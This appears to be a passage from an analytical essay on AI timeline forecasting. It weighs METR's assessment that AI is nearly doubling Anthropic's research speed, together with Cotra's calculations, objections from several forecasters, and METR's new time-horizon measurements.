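Cotra called METR's assessment the most important new evidence about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. She mainly argues that doubling the overall rate of progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

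The company in the earlier example normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so it needs an 81-fold gain in a year to double its rate of progress. If compute still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Cotra allows for a range of two to three years' worth.

Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so that the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of each. To double or triple that rate with the same computing power, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help to keep up the new pace. She therefore thinks AI may now be speeding up their work about tenfold,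 though she calls this very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which fits well but is weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey about automation, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors were merging per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, although others at METR disagreed. A forecaster could accept a twofold speedup while doubting a tenfold one.

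If Cotra is right, the acceleration could compound, because better models would help researchers build still better models faster. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted.

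The assessment also matters for Anthropic's capability threshold for AI research. Anthropic can meet this threshold if its pace of progress doubles and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. It wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If the error in METR's estimate of 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that estimate alone implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. METR raised its conclusion to about 2 based on wider evidence, but a forecaster should still treat the threshold as about as likely as not to have been crossed.

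There had been earlier signs. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, however, that in the private version Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

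Mowshowitz made only a minor revision after METR's assessment because he had already made his major ones. He thinks anyone who had to make a large one had probably made a mistake earlier, which is again the argument for full revision. A surprise alone does not prove a mistake, since about one in 25 of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 4% chance will happen. But he points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Forecasters who in August had put the chance of a 1.7-times speedup at a few per cent should have raised it when the system card came out, and would then have needed a smaller revision in November.

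Some people outside this group revised too. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, Mowshowitz reports.

### Reasons to move less

The economist's distinction between labour and other inputs also leads to an objection. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that computing power for experiments is a likely cause. In Cotra's calculation, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate of algorithmic progress. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as the old trend implied, its researchers would need to work only 4.5 times as fast. Progress would be just as rapid, but less of it would come from AI, and it could slow when the company ran short of chips.

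Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and the shorter timelines, but came to think that people were revising too quickly. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more AI research, so anything that speeds up the research brings both milestones closer. People with long timelines usually reject this assumption because they expect AI to need data from the rest of the world, such as the results of slow projects in other fields, which no amount of AI research can supply. METR's findings should not change their minds about that, so they can move their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher a long way and their date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI much less.

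Another objection concerns timing. After METR's assessment came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's models had begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that speedup to AIs doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no speedup in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later. This would also help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer.

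The explanation fits the beginning of the acceleration better than its continuation. METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, and its 80% refers to October 2026. Future scores could help settle the question. A new training method would raise the rate of progress once, and scores should then rise in a straight line. If AI is driving the acceleration, the line should keep getting steeper unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

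The existing data are too sparse to show which is happening. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by faster growth. In this fit, the rate after the jump was 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. dprkay's tentative view is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. dprkay also notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes pointed to hiring, with one ranking it first among the causes and the other putting it in the top two. If the overall ratio is 1.65 and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speedup from AI is about 1.5.

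OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI could nearly double progress at Anthropic, we might expect clear effects at OpenAI too. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes from OpenAI's own figures that its researchers' use of AI had grown about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. This is some evidence against a large speedup, but it doesn't rule one out, because researchers with a fixed supply of computing power cannot run many more experiments however fast they work, and they may use AI to choose better ones.

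### The time horizons of 20 November

Two weeks after the assessment, METR published new measurements of public models. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

This is good evidence for the faster of the two trends that forecasters were choosing between in January, which had doubling times of about seven and four months. It is much weaker evidence that the rate of progress has since doubled. As dprkay notes, a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so doubling the rate should halve the doubling time. A fall from 4 months to 3.6 means the rate rose by only 11%. This does not contradict what METR found inside Anthropic, because the time horizons come from several developers' public models and a trend fitted to a long period understates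 a recent acceleration.

Measurement has also become harder. If time horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR first estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, they would have reached about 49 hours in a year. The new figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, so a forecaster cannot add it directly to the old series and conclude that progress has slowed.

METR also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the filtered model's typical run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the failure to design a useful evaluation.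 Anthropic's unreleased models may have better judgement, and many human researchers might fail the same test, so the evidence is modest. If the forecaster with a 68% credence in the large speedup thinks the failure is 1.5 times as likely without the speedup as with it, she should lower her credence to 59% and her forecast for the end of 2027 from 59% to 53%.

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6, she expected the true figure to exceed 100 hours. With about six weeks of the year left, METR's figure was 27 hours, much closer to her January forecast. The match is partly luck, because the tasks changed, and unreleased models may do better, but so far her March revision looks like an overreaction.
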